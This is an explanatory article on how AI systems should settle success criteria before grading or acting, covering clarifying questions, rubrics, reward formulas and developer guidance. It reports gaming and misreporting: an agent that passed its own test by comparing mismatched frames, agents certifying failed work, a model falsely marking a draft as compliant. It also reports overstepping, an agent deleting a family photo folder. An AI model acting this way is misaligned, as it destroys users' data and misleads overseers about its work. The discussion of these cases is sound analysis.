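# Should an AI Ask What Good Looks Like Before Judging or Acting?

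## What it means to set success criteria before a task

A success criterion is a stated condition that a good result should meet. People who give work to one another rely on such conditions but rarely write them down, because a colleague usually knows enough about the job to guess them. AI systems based on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text) now do much of the same work, often with less of that background. An AI given a task can ask the person what would count as success, write its own criteria, or start work and let the standard emerge. Researchers and developers disagree about which approach is best, both for judging, where an AI grades or compares pieces of work, and for acting, where it carries out a task itself, often with tools.

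### Two everyday requests

Suppose a teacher gives an AI forty pupils' essays and asks for the best three for the school magazine. "Best" could mean the most accomplished or the most fun for a parent to read. The magazine has a page limit that the teacher hasn't mentioned. She may want writers from different year groups, and she would surely rather not print three essays about the same school trip. Variety depends on how the three essays fit together, so an AI that scored each essay separately and picked the top three could fail to provide it even if every score were right.

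Suppose someone asks an AI agent (a model with tools that let it change things such as files) to tidy a photo library. The agent could sort the photos by date, trip or the people in them. It could delete near-identical shots or keep them. A blurred photo is a poor one, but it may be the only photo of somebody's grandmother. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, publishes a guide to a similar job, tidying a cluttered desktop. The guide lists the preferred folder structure and the rules for what to keep, archive or delete as optional context, so a person can start the agent without having decided either.

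A mistaken action can be much harder to undo than a mistaken verdict. The teacher can read the three essays and ask the AI for a different one, but deleted photos may be gone for good. In February 2026, the venture capitalist Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's desktop agent, Claude Cowork, to organise his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1441*). By his account, the agent deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, which Apple's support staff later helped him recover. Better criteria would probably not have saved the folder, since the agent's own explanation, quoted by Futurism, was that its script ran a delete command on a folder it took to be empty.

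### Four ways to respond

The simplest response is to ask. The AI might ask the teacher whether the three essays should cover different subjects, or ask the owner of the photos whether it may delete duplicates. The answer comes from the one person who knows, but the work stops until she gives it, and she may not have an answer ready.

An AI can instead propose criteria and wait for approval. It might tell the teacher that it will look for an original idea, prose that a reader outside the class can follow, and three different subjects. She might cut one of these and add a word limit. For the photos, it might suggest folders by year and event, a separate folder where duplicates can be reviewed, and no deletions. Correcting a draft takes less effort than writing criteria from scratch, but a busy person may approve a draft without much thought.

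An AI makes a stated assumption when it announces its interpretation and acts on it without waiting for an answer. This works well for the essays. The AI hands over three titles with a note that it assumed the magazine wanted variety, and a teacher who disagrees has lost a few minutes. With the photo library, this is safe only as long as every step can be undone, since the owner may not read the note until the agent has finished.

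The AI can also act without saying anything. The teacher then receives three titles and cannot tell whether the AI chose them for spelling or ideas. Silence is still right for many gaps in the instructions, since people don't want to be asked whether to call a folder "Summer 2024" or "2024 Summer".

Some of this shows up in usage data. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled 500,000 completed turns in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the agent's next stop. Claude stopped to offer a choice between proposed approaches in 35% of cases, to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%, and to get approval before an action in 11%. These shares are rough because Claude also classified the cases. A count of stops also leaves out any gaps in a request that the agent passed over without asking.

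In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed or blurred some of the details in research questions and gave the questions to three deep research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. The agents had trouble recognising that anything important was missing, and even when they did, they often went ahead without asking.

### What makes a request underspecified

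Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define underspecification as the omission of essential requirements, which leaves several valid but inconsistent behaviours possible. It differs from ambiguity, which is a property of language, because it arises between a request and its context, as She, Liang and Kang (2026) point out in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*. "Tidy my photo library" is incomplete for an agent that has never seen the library, but it may be complete for one with a record of how the owner sorted last year's pictures. In the paper's own example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a request, and the agent takes this as an instruction to pay overdue tickets, although rejecting the request or just reporting it would have fitted the words equally well.

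Almost every request leaves something open, so an AI needs a way to tell which gaps matter. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) includes a usable test, an instruction for the agent to consider whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option or most likely has a specific intent that they failed to communicate. A user would be satisfied with any sensible word order in a folder name, but most likely has a specific intent about which blurred photos to delete.

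To make their test questions realistic, Wen and colleagues collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a research agent, and compared the researchers' opening questions with their final versions. In 176 of 203 pairs, the final question contained information that the opening one lacked. Of those 176 opening questions, 45% lacked limits of scope such as a period or a place, 37% lacked the right technical term, and 33% lacked preferences, which include the criteria for a good answer. The sample was small, and all three researchers worked in technical fields, but they had good reason to be precise and often became so only after they had seen a reply.

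A model can sometimes guess what a person has left out. Yang and colleagues drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, such as giving travel advice, and checked whether models met the ones the prompt did not mention. Models of that time met 41.1% of these almost every time. They did much better on format (70.7%) than on conditional requirements (22.9%), such as a warning about the weather when it is relevant. A new version of the same model could also stop meeting requirements that the old one had met. Stronger models guessed more requirements, so today's figures are probably higher. But the same pattern is plausible for later models, because conventions that nearly everyone shares are easier to infer than needs that arise only in particular circumstances.

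### Rubrics, judges and scores

A rubric is a list of success criteria, often weighted, used to guide or score a piece of work. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses lists of two to ten yes-or-no checks, each covering one condition. Some conditions are stated in the request and others are implied by it. A walking tour for elderly people, for example, needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. Other rubrics describe several levels of performance for each criterion, as a school mark scheme does. The wording of each criterion matters. Anthropic's *Define outcomes*, a page of instructions for developers, recommends checking that a file contains a price column with numeric values rather than that the data looks good.

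Somebody or something then has to apply the rubric. In AI research this is usually a judge, meaning a model that scores or compares answers, with or without a rubric to go by. The usual score, which Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out for training, is a weighted share:

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Say the teacher's rubric has three criteria: an original idea (weight 3), prose that an outsider can follow (weight 2) and a length within the page limit (weight 1). An essay that meets only the first and third criteria scores (3 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2 + 1) = 4/6, or 0.67. An essay that meets only the second and third criteria scores 3/6, or 0.5. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for training models to write rubrics, weights all criteria equally, so the two essays would tie with two criteria met out of three.

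A rubric can also give faults negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an answer that avoids a fault earns the absolute value of that fault's weight. If the teacher adds "names a classmate without permission" with weight −2, the possible total becomes 8. The essay that scored 0.67 now gets 6/8, or 0.75, if it avoids this fault and 4/8, or 0.5, if it doesn't.

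Calculating a score from weighted criteria is simple, but all the contentious decisions are made beforehand. Someone has already decided, for example, that originality counts three times as much as length and that nothing outside the list of criteria counts at all.

### Who writes the criteria, when, and who sees them

Discussions of success criteria tend to conflate three independent choices. One is who writes the rubric. The teacher can write it, or the AI that will choose the essays can write its own, called a self-generated rubric. A panel of experienced editors could also write a reference rubric for researchers to compare with the AI's. Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of authorship by giving the same judge the same pairs of answers with no rubric, with a rubric the judge had written, and with one that people had written.

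Zhang and colleagues had their annotators work from the instruction alone, before they saw any answers, so that no particular answer could shape the criteria. A teacher who writes her criteria after reading ten essays may find that she now cares about humour, which she had not considered before. When looking at actual outputs changes a person's criteria, this is called criteria drift, and people disagree about whether it is an error or a form of learning. Criteria can also be set before a task but after looking at a finished example. Anthropic's instructions advise a user without a rubric to give Claude an example of good work, have it analyse what makes the example good, and turn the analysis into criteria.

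Criteria set before a task may or may not be visible to the person who requested it. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes an "outcomes" feature in which the user writes a rubric, the agent works towards it, and a separate grader checks the result without access to the agent's reasoning. If the work falls short, the grader reports what needs to change and the agent tries again, without a person having to review each attempt. The user, agent and grader all have the same rubric. An AI picking essays for a teacher could instead write a careful rubric in its private reasoning, apply it faithfully and return only three titles. It would have set criteria before the task, but the teacher would have had no chance to correct them.

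### Why the matter has grown

Agents now work for longer without a person watching. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest turns (the top 0.1%) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, while the median stayed near 45 seconds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, in which people made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, including what counts as done, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. Each message from a person led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred, so an agent can take many steps toward the wrong idea of "done" before anyone checks.

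More recent sources describe even longer tasks. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own. *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, a guide for software engineers, covers agents whose tasks take days or weeks.

Developers now also use rubrics to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a scoring rule gives each answer a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make answers with high rewards more likely. The aim is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average reward over the training requests and the model's answers to them. For mathematics and code, a program can often supply the reward by checking the result or running tests, but no program can check medical advice in this way.

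Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, used rubrics to train a model. For each medical or scientific question, a stronger model wrote 7 to 20 criteria based on a reference answer. The model in training then produced 16 answers, and a judge used the rubric to assign each one a reward. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best version scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than a model whose judge had simply rated answers from 1 to 10. In that version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single overall mark. Scoring each criterion separately and taking a weighted sum is easier to inspect, but they found that fixed weights could be brittle.

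The practice has spread quickly. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) trace it from fixed lists of principles in 2022 to rubrics for each request, then to rubrics that change while the model trains. A poor criterion can do more harm in a training rubric than in a teacher's rubric for one issue of a magazine, because it can shape how the model answers everyone.

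### Three views and five questions

Some people think an AI should first ask the person what they want, because the person is the authority on that. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. Others think the AI should write its own criteria before it begins, which gives it a definite standard without taking up anyone's time. A third view is that standards emerge from the work, because people often learn what they want by looking at results, and criteria written beforehand will leave out what they learn.

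Much of the disagreement is about five questions. The case for self-generated rubrics depends on the first two, which are whether models write the criteria that people would write and whether those criteria favour the model's own answers. The third is whether fixed criteria narrow the task, so that a model learns to raise its score without doing better work, which researchers call reward hacking. The fourth is when a clarifying question is worth interrupting the person, since asking avoids some of these problems. The fifth is whether stated criteria help people oversee an AI, which depends on whether the AI actually follows them and whether anyone reads them.

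## The view that an AI should ask the person first

The case for asking is that a request can leave out preferences that only the person can supply. Suppose a teacher asks an AI to pick three student essays for the school magazine. The AI can check last year's issue to see how many pages the magazine has, but it can't look up whether she would rather print polished essays or funny ones, because that depends only on what she wants. A better model will guess right more often, since it has more information about teachers and magazines, but this teacher may be unusual, and she could tell it her preference in a few seconds.

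Answering a question takes a few seconds, which is usually less time than it takes to correct a wrong guess. If an AI gives a teacher the wrong three essays, the teacher has to read them, work out why they seem wrong and explain the problem.

Another argument for asking is that the decision belongs to the person. OpenAI makes this argument in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the latest version in which OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces their judgement with its own. If a model predicts that a user will regret sending an angry email, it may say so, but it should not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

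If an AI followed this argument to its limit, it would ask about everything, and the person would do most of the work. Anyone who favours asking therefore needs a way to choose which questions the AI asks.

### A rule for deciding when to ask

Decision theory offers a simple rule: ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of asking. Let *p* be the AI's confidence in its best guess, *V* the value of the right result, *W* the value of the wrong one (often negative) and *c* the cost of asking. The two options are then worth:

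acting on the guess = *p* × *V* + (1 − *p*) × *W*

asking first = *V* − *c*

Asking is better when (1 − *p*) × (*V* − *W*) > *c*. The left side is the chance that the guess is wrong multiplied by how much worse the wrong result is than the right one.

Suppose a right result is worth 10 and asking first subtracts 2, so that asking is always worth 8. The agent tidying the photo library is 70% sure that the owner wants near-identical shots deleted. Deletion is irreversible, so a mistake is worth −20. Deleting without asking is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, so the agent should ask. It is also 95% sure that she wants folders named by year, and a mistake there is worth only −1 because she can rename them. Naming the folders without asking is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−1) = 9.45, so the agent should go ahead.

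These two cases differ in both confidence and stakes, so the table varies each factor separately and adds a much worse error. Each figure is the value of acting, to be compared with 8 for asking.

| Confidence in the guess | Error worth −1 | Error worth −20 | Error worth −100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 6.7 | 1 | −23 |
| 95% | 9.45 | 8.5 | 4.5 |

An agent that is 70% confident should ask even when a mistake does almost no harm, because a wrong guess still misses out on a result worth 10. At 95% confidence it should act even when a mistake is worth −20, though acting is only slightly better than asking. The confidence it needs before acting is 1 − *c* ÷ (*V* − *W*), or 82%, 93% and 98% for the three errors. Fifteen years of family photos are surely worth more than 100 on this scale, so an agent that might delete them would need to be even more confident.

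An agent can often do better than either option by making its mistakes easy to undo. Suppose it moves the suspected duplicates to a separate folder and leaves the owner a note. If she wanted them kept where they were, having to put them back lowers the value of the result from 10 to 7. Acting at 70% confidence is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1, which is more than asking is worth. This is why acting on a stated assumption can be better than asking, provided she reads the note.

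The rule's main assumption is that the person knows the answer and gives it correctly. If her answer is right only with probability *q*, asking is worthwhile when *q* − *p* > *c* ÷ (*V* − *W*). In the deletion example that threshold is 2 ÷ 30, or about 7 percentage points, so an agent that is 70% sure should ask only if her answer will be right at least 77% of the time. Even the owner can be wrong, since she may say "yes, delete the duplicates" having forgotten that some are copies she spent an evening retouching.

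The rule also assumes that the AI's confidence is accurate. A model that reports 95% confidence but is right 70% of the time will skip questions it ought to ask. A model that never notices the gap, as often happened with the research agents that Wen and colleagues tested, won't apply the rule at all. The disruption from asking also varies. It may be trivial for someone at the keyboard, but an agent that stops at midnight to ask a question could sit idle until morning.

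### Letting the model run the interview

If a person's answers are useful, a model might do well to interview them fully before it starts. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* and called it generative active task elicitation (GATE). At the time, people usually specified a task by writing a prompt or labelling examples, and with both methods they had to foresee what the model would need to know. For example, someone who says they like articles about tennis might follow the professional tour or want to improve their serve.

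Li and colleagues framed the problem as minimising a sum:

*α* × specification cost + *β* × disagreement

Specification cost is the person's time and mental effort. Disagreement is the distance between the model's choices and the ones the person would have made. The weights *α* and *β* set how much each of these counts. This is the same trade-off as in the rule above, applied to a whole conversation. The experiments held the time at five minutes and compared how well the model predicted people's choices afterwards, without trying to put values on *α* and *β*.

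The model was GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time. It was given a short description of the subject and the conversation so far, and it asked the participant questions in one of three styles. It could invent a case and ask for a verdict, ask a yes-or-no question, or ask an open-ended question. After the five minutes, GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated how likely the participant was to say yes to each of a set of new cases. The participant answered the same cases. If GPT-4 gave a 0.8 chance of yes, it scored 0.8 when the participant said yes and 0.2 when they said no. Li and colleagues tracked the improvement minute by minute, so a method that improved predictions quickly scored higher than one that reached the same level later.

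Each of the 388 participants worked on one of three subjects: which online articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. The researchers picked subjects without a single correct answer that a model could have learned in training. For all three, one comparison group wrote a paragraph describing their preferences. For the articles, two other groups labelled existing examples, which the software picked either at random or to cover a wide range of topics.

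GPT-4 predicted people better after an interview than with no information about them in all three subjects, but for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only when GPT-4 had asked about concrete cases. Interviews beat written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when speed was also counted. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs in every subject. Participants found the interviews no more mentally demanding than writing, and often less. With only 20 to 30 people for each method in each subject, the study was too small to distinguish the methods reliably on the moral questions.

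Li and colleagues also measured how much people's answers differed. For a yes-or-no question, disagreement runs from 0 bits, when everyone gives the same answer, to 1 bit, when they split evenly. The average was 0.77 bits, which is about the level when a little over three-quarters of people give the same answer. People were sharply divided on many questions but agreed almost completely on many others. An interview is useful for the divisive questions, since the model could have guessed the answers to the rest.

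GPT-4 had no explicit way to work out which question would teach it most. Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, added one, in a system called OPEN. GPT-4 first listed ten features that might matter to a reader of news, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranked them by importance. OPEN then treated a person's taste as a set of weights *θ*, one for each feature, and an article as a list of feature values *φ*. The chance that the person prefers article *a* to article *b* is:

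P(*a* over *b*) = *σ*(*θ*·*φ*(*a*) − *θ*·*φ*(*b*))

Here *θ*·*φ*(*a*) is the article's total score, and *σ* turns any number into a probability. If *a* scores 2 and *b* scores 1, the person picks *a* about 73% of the time. If the scores are equal, the person is equally likely to pick either.

The weights were unknown, so OPEN kept a large collection of imaginary readers with different tastes. For every possible question of the form "would you prefer an article with these two features or one with those two?", it calculated how much the answer would reduce its uncertainty on average. It then picked a question that was likely to divide the imaginary readers in an informative way, because a question that nearly all of them would answer alike would provide very little information. GPT-4 put the question into ordinary language and made up an example article for each option. After each answer, OPEN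 gave more weight to the imaginary readers who would have answered the same way, and chose the next question.

About 40 people took part in each version of the experiment. They answered questions for five minutes and then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. In one comparison version, GPT-4 asked open-ended questions, and in another it wrote its own either-or questions. In a third, participants saw the features OPEN had chosen as a bare list and had to interpret it themselves.

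With the same prediction method, OPEN's questions led to better predictions than GPT-4's own either-or questions. GPT-4 also made worse predictions from the answers to OPEN's questions than OPEN's own calculation did. So GPT-4 both asked less useful questions and made less use of the replies. Handa and colleagues report that OPEN as a whole beat earlier methods of both kinds, although open-ended questions did far better than either-or ones in some of the comparisons. One likely reason is that an open question lets people mention something missing from the model's list.

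Both studies are out of date as measurements of what models can do. GPT-4 is several generations old, and choosing news articles is very different from delegating a piece of work. The researchers in both studies also told the model to ask questions. Studies of today's agents, such as the one by Wen and colleagues, now examine whether an agent recognizes on its own that it needs to ask. That depends a lot on what developers train their models to do.

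### What developers tell their models to do

In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) accepted that an agent cannot ask for confirmation at every step. It required instead that the agent and the user share a clear understanding of the agent's scope of autonomy, the agreed limits on what it may do before it must come back. A scope had three parts:

- the sub-goals that the agent may pursue;
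- the side effects that are acceptable, such as money spent or data accessed, and how to trade them off;
- the points at which the agent must pause for clarification or approval.

Sometimes the product sets the scope, as when a programmer turns on a setting that applies code changes automatically. For complex tasks, the agent could negotiate a scope with the user, much as a consulting firm submits a scope of work. OpenAI wanted scopes that software could check and enforce, and suggested a record called ScopeOfAutonomy with the fields *allowed_tools*, *latest_time*, *max_cost*, *tool_constraints* and *additional_details*. Every scope needed a time limit, after which the agent would stop until the user confirmed a new scope. The agent had to stay within the scope even when leaving it seemed to be in the user's interest, and so did any other agents it called on.

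In OpenAI's worked example, a user asks the model to book a business trip through a saved travel account, with flights from San Francisco to London for 15–18 March, a hotel near Canary Wharf and ground transport. Before booking anything, the model replies with a plan. It will assume the user prefers non-stop flights, reserve three nights at a hotel, arrange transfers, spend no more than $4,000 and finish within 24 hours. It then asks for corrections and permission to start.

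The user never mentioned non-stop flights, a budget or a deadline. The model filled these in, so the user only has to read a short list and object to whatever is wrong. The plan would also fill in much of a ScopeOfAutonomy record, with $4,000 as *max_cost* and the end of the 24 hours as *latest_time*. Some programming agents work similarly. For example, Claude Code's Plan Mode proposes a plan before changing any files.

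Asking is also more worthwhile when one message covers several points. Suppose the model has four such gaps to fill and is 95% sure of each guess. With an error worth −20, acting on one guess is worth 8.5 in the table above, compared with 8 for asking, so none of the four would justify a question of its own. But if the guesses are independent and any one mistake spoils the trip, the chance of getting all four right is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. Acting on all four is then worth only about 4.4, while asking about them in a single message is still worth 8.

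For ordinary conversation, OpenAI leaned against asking first. If a user pastes in only an error message, the model should assume they want an explanation. Where the intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions as appropriate. It should presume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and so avoid trivial questions. OpenAI also worried that people who have to confirm every small action will start approving whatever appears by habit. Each needless question then makes the answer to the next one less reliable, which the simple rule of asking first does not take into account.

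Assuming that the user is average works well where people agree, but badly on questions like those that divided the GATE participants. OpenAI asked for more caution when an agent can do lasting damage. For example, if a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the model should offer to archive them instead, and it should show the user its list of newsletters before unsubscribing from any.

OpenAI has since revised the document. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the version of 29 October 2026, OpenAI argued that models whose actions have larger consequences must understand people's intentions as well as their specific instructions. The first of the new version's five core values is faithfulness to human intent. A new subsection covers how past conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's view of what someone wants, according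 to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). In the rule's terms, using context is a way to raise *p* without interrupting anyone. Context can also mislead, and OpenAI tells the model not to infer that users want it to take a side merely because it thinks they would like to hear that.

Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on ambiguous requests as telling the model to cover all the possibilities if it can, and otherwise to seek clarification or offer a safer alternative. The model should also check with people when it expects that they would not endorse their own request on reflection. Users can now explicitly override the section on side effects, which nobody could override before. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though he passes on an AI model's assessment that it makes little difference in practice. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook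 around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the document.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and conduct it wants from the model and reserves asking for clarification for cases of "genuine ambiguity". Anthropic expects Claude to work out most of the rest from the person's underlying goals and the standards they would take for granted. Because waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on long autonomous tasks, Claude should look for alternatives. It could send a question and do other work in the meantime, which reduces the delay, or make choices that are visible and easy to reverse, so that mistakes are easier to correct. Anthropic does advise pausing just before a potentially destructive action, because that is when confirmation is most likely to be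 worth the delay.

Both companies, then, want their models to ask first only when the stakes are high and the context gives no answer, which is roughly what the rule recommends. They differ in how much they write down. OpenAI's 2025 text gave the agent an explicit agreement to stay within, so a third party could check afterwards whether the agent had complied. It would be harder to check whether Claude had correctly recognised a genuine ambiguity.

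### People who do not yet know what they want

The most serious objection in principle to asking first is that people often don't have an answer to give. One participant in the GATE study wrote that a valid email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", and later accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had presumably not thought of universities. In that part of the study, GPT-4 was slightly worse at predicting people's preferences when given paragraphs they had written about those preferences than when given no information. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this could be noise, but it is what one would expect if people sincerely describe rules they don't hold.

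If asked what makes a good essay, a teacher might say "originality" and then pass over the most original essay because it is unpleasant to read. Her answer would be honest, but an AI that followed it to the letter would disappoint her. People who think standards emerge from the work consider this kind of criteria drift normal.

The usual reply is that the model can ask about a concrete example. People are often better at reacting to an example than at stating a rule. The model can show an email address that ends in ".edu" and ask whether it is acceptable, instead of asking which addresses are acceptable. GATE did this by inventing cases, and this was the only style of question that produced a significant improvement for email addresses. OPEN showed a sample article beside each option for the same reason.

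Examples might also push people towards preferences they would not otherwise have had. Li and colleagues looked for this by comparing the test answers of people the model had interviewed with those of people who had written a paragraph, and found no shift. This is somewhat reassuring, but they compared only group averages, and the conversations lasted five minutes and covered subjects on which many people already had opinions.

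Concrete options answer the objection only to the extent that the AI can produce them with little work. The photo agent could sort twenty pictures by date and the same twenty by trip, and ask the owner which she prefers. It could show her three pairs of near-identical shots and ask which ones she would delete. But the teacher's wish for three essays that go well together is about the finished selection. To show her two versions of it, the AI would have to read all forty essays and choose twice. By then it would have done most of the work it was supposed to ask about first.

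## The view that an AI should write its own criteria first

An AI that writes its own criteria already has the knowledge that goes into them, so supporters of this approach have to explain what the writing adds. One answer is that writing the criteria first commits the AI to a standard, whereas a judge who sets the standard after seeing the candidates can adjust it to suit a favourite. The other is that a written list helps the AI keep track of the requirements while it works.

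### Fixing the standard before seeing the candidates

A small change in a rubric's weights can reverse a verdict. Under the teacher's rubric for the school magazine, the essay with an original idea (weight 3) beat the one with clear prose (weight 2) by 4/6 to 3/6. Swapping those two weights reverses the scores. A judge that prefers the second essay for some other reason can make it win by deciding that clear prose matters most in a magazine, while still describing both essays accurately.

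Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005), in *Constructed Criteria*, reported that people shifted their hiring criteria to favor a man. Participants evaluated applicants for police chief, some tough and streetwise and others better educated, and the researchers varied whether a man or a woman had each set of credentials. Participants rated whichever credentials the man had as more important for the job, although they did not rate men as tougher or better educated than women with the same credentials. In a further experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who committed to hiring criteria before they learned the applicant's gender.

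The original samples were small, and the main effect has not replicated. *Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), which Uhlmann co-authored, combined the first police-chief experiment with one from a 2007 follow-up and had far more statistical power. Male evaluators slightly favoured female applicants, by 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had no consistent preference. Of 194 scientists who forecast the results, 184 had predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against women. The applicant's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria, although participants who considered themselves highly objective shifted the criteria in favour of women. Tierney and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who know this kind of study try not to look sexist. *Effects of self-perceived objectivity on hiring decisions*, by a Japanese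 team, repeated another of the 2007 experiments with male students and found no significant effects.

Neither team retested the commitment step. But commitment can only remove a bias that exists, so the 2005 result is weak support for it.

Better evidence comes from *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (Ebersole, 2019). In one large experiment, participants read about studies that compared home care with day care for young children. Some studies assigned children at random, and others statistically matched similar children. Participants who learned the results straight away tended to reject the method of whichever study contradicted their beliefs. When participants had to say which method they considered more valid before learning the results, their prior beliefs no longer predicted how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more.

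Tierney and colleagues reanalysed these data to see whether the bias came from what people believed or from what they hoped. Some participants used day care, or planned to, but believed that home care was better for children. They favoured the evidence that fitted their belief, even though it was unwelcome. This makes the argument easier to extend to AI, because it does not require a judge that wants a particular answer to win. A judge that expects a certain style to be better could bend its criteria in the same way. Experiments on people can't show whether models do this.

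Ebersole also found that predictions people made before a hard anagram task were further from their actual results than the predictions others reported afterwards. People asked afterwards seem to have reconstructed an expectation that fitted what had happened. A judge who writes criteria after reading the essays could likewise fit the criteria to the essays without noticing.

Some AI researchers now have a model write criteria before it sees any answers. In *SERPO* (2026), which trains models on open-ended questions, the model that writes the first rubric gets only the question, much as Zhang and colleagues' human annotators worked from the instruction alone. *MatrixReward* (2026) instead gives its rubric writer four answers in order of quality, and the writer uses the differences between them to find three to five criteria. To limit the influence of those particular answers, the instructions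 tell the writer to treat the ranking as guidance, never mention the four answers, and make sure the criteria also suit other valid answers. Seeing the answers shows the writer where real answers differ, which it would have to guess from the question alone.

Committing to criteria first matters for acting too, since an agent can otherwise decide what counts as finished after seeing what it has made. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes agents that had to produce a hardware design for a games console, with only a test program to run on it. They did not have the picture that the grader would compare with theirs, so each agent had to write its own test. One wrote a software model of the console and counted the mismatches between the model's picture and the design's. It reached zero by comparing frame 60 from the model with frame 40 from the design. An agent running in a different harness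 (the software that connects a model to its tools) reached zero by fixing the remaining defect. If the first agent had committed to comparing the same frame in both, it could not have passed its own test that way.

But committing to a standard only keeps it fixed, even if it is wrong. The same researchers reviewed 45 tasks that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had failed in the first harness, and point to 35 reports in which the agent had certified its own work. They think an agent that checks its work still needs to be given the right criterion to check against. In three other cases, the agent noticed a discrepancy and blamed something outside its work, such as a fault in its own test.

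### Keeping the requirements in view

The guidance argument is more practical. A request can have many conditions, and forgetting one may spoil the rest. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) illustrates this with a programming task. The agent had to compile SQLite, a database program, with a tool that records which lines of code run, and make the result available from the command line. An ordinary agent did much of the work but missed a condition required to pass. The harness had the agent turn the task into a list of six conditions, including where to build the program and leaving the supplied source archive intact. It then checked part of the list in each round before moving on. This is a single case, chosen by the harness's developers.

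Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, tested the idea much more systematically. They trained a model to write a rubric for every request and then an answer. A language model produces text piece by piece, and everything already on the page influences what comes next, so a rubric at the top affects the whole answer. In symbols, the probability of the full output is:

P(rubric and answer | request) = P(rubric | request) × P(answer | request and rubric)

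The main experiments used Qwen3-8B-Base, a small open-weight model from Alibaba with 8 billion parameters. It got the format wrong about 20% of the time, so the researchers first trained it to imitate rubrics and answers that a stronger model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, had written for up to 5,000 requests. They then used reinforcement learning on another 27,000 requests, each with a reference rubric from an existing dataset.

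Both the model's own rubrics and the reference rubrics divided criteria into hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as being helpful. A separate model that the researchers had trained as a verifier decided which criteria an answer met. It was correct 93.2% of the time, up from 86.3% before training. The score was again a weighted share of the criteria met, with each hard rule counting twice as much as a principle.

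The reward combined three terms:

reward = 0.3 × score on the reference rubric + 0.5 × score on the model's own rubric + 0.2 × format term

The format term was there because a model that earns reward for meeting its own criteria could write a few trivial ones. If the output was readable and contained *n* criteria, the term was:

format term = max(0, 1 − |*n* − 10| ÷ 5)

The term is 1 for ten criteria and falls to 0 at five or fifteen. The researchers chose this range because almost all the reference rubrics fell within it, and ten was the most common length. The term depends only on the number of criteria, so it doesn't stop the model from writing ten easy ones.

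Yu and colleagues expected the model's rubrics to improve even though the reward didn't score them directly. If an answer follows the model's own rubric and also does well on the reference rubric, training makes the whole output more likely, including the model's rubric.

### Thirty words in capitals

In one example, a user asks for advice on writing a reflective essay about how their life has changed since starting college. The reply must be in English, with all words capitalised, and no longer than 30 words.

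A model trained on reference rubrics, but without writing its own, gave a sensible 14-word sentence in ordinary lower case. Another version, which could think before answering, listed the length limit and the requirement for capitals, wrote a draft, and checked it against each point. It marked the draft as short enough and in capitals, but the draft was 42 words long and in ordinary case. The draft also read like a passage from the essay, though the user had asked for advice.

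The Think-with-Rubrics model listed four hard rules (English, capitals, at most 30 words, recommendations for the essay) and two principles (be concise, address the request directly). Its answer was 16 words long, all in capitals. The advice was to start with a clarifying question, identify key changes, reflect on causes and impacts, and conclude with insights.

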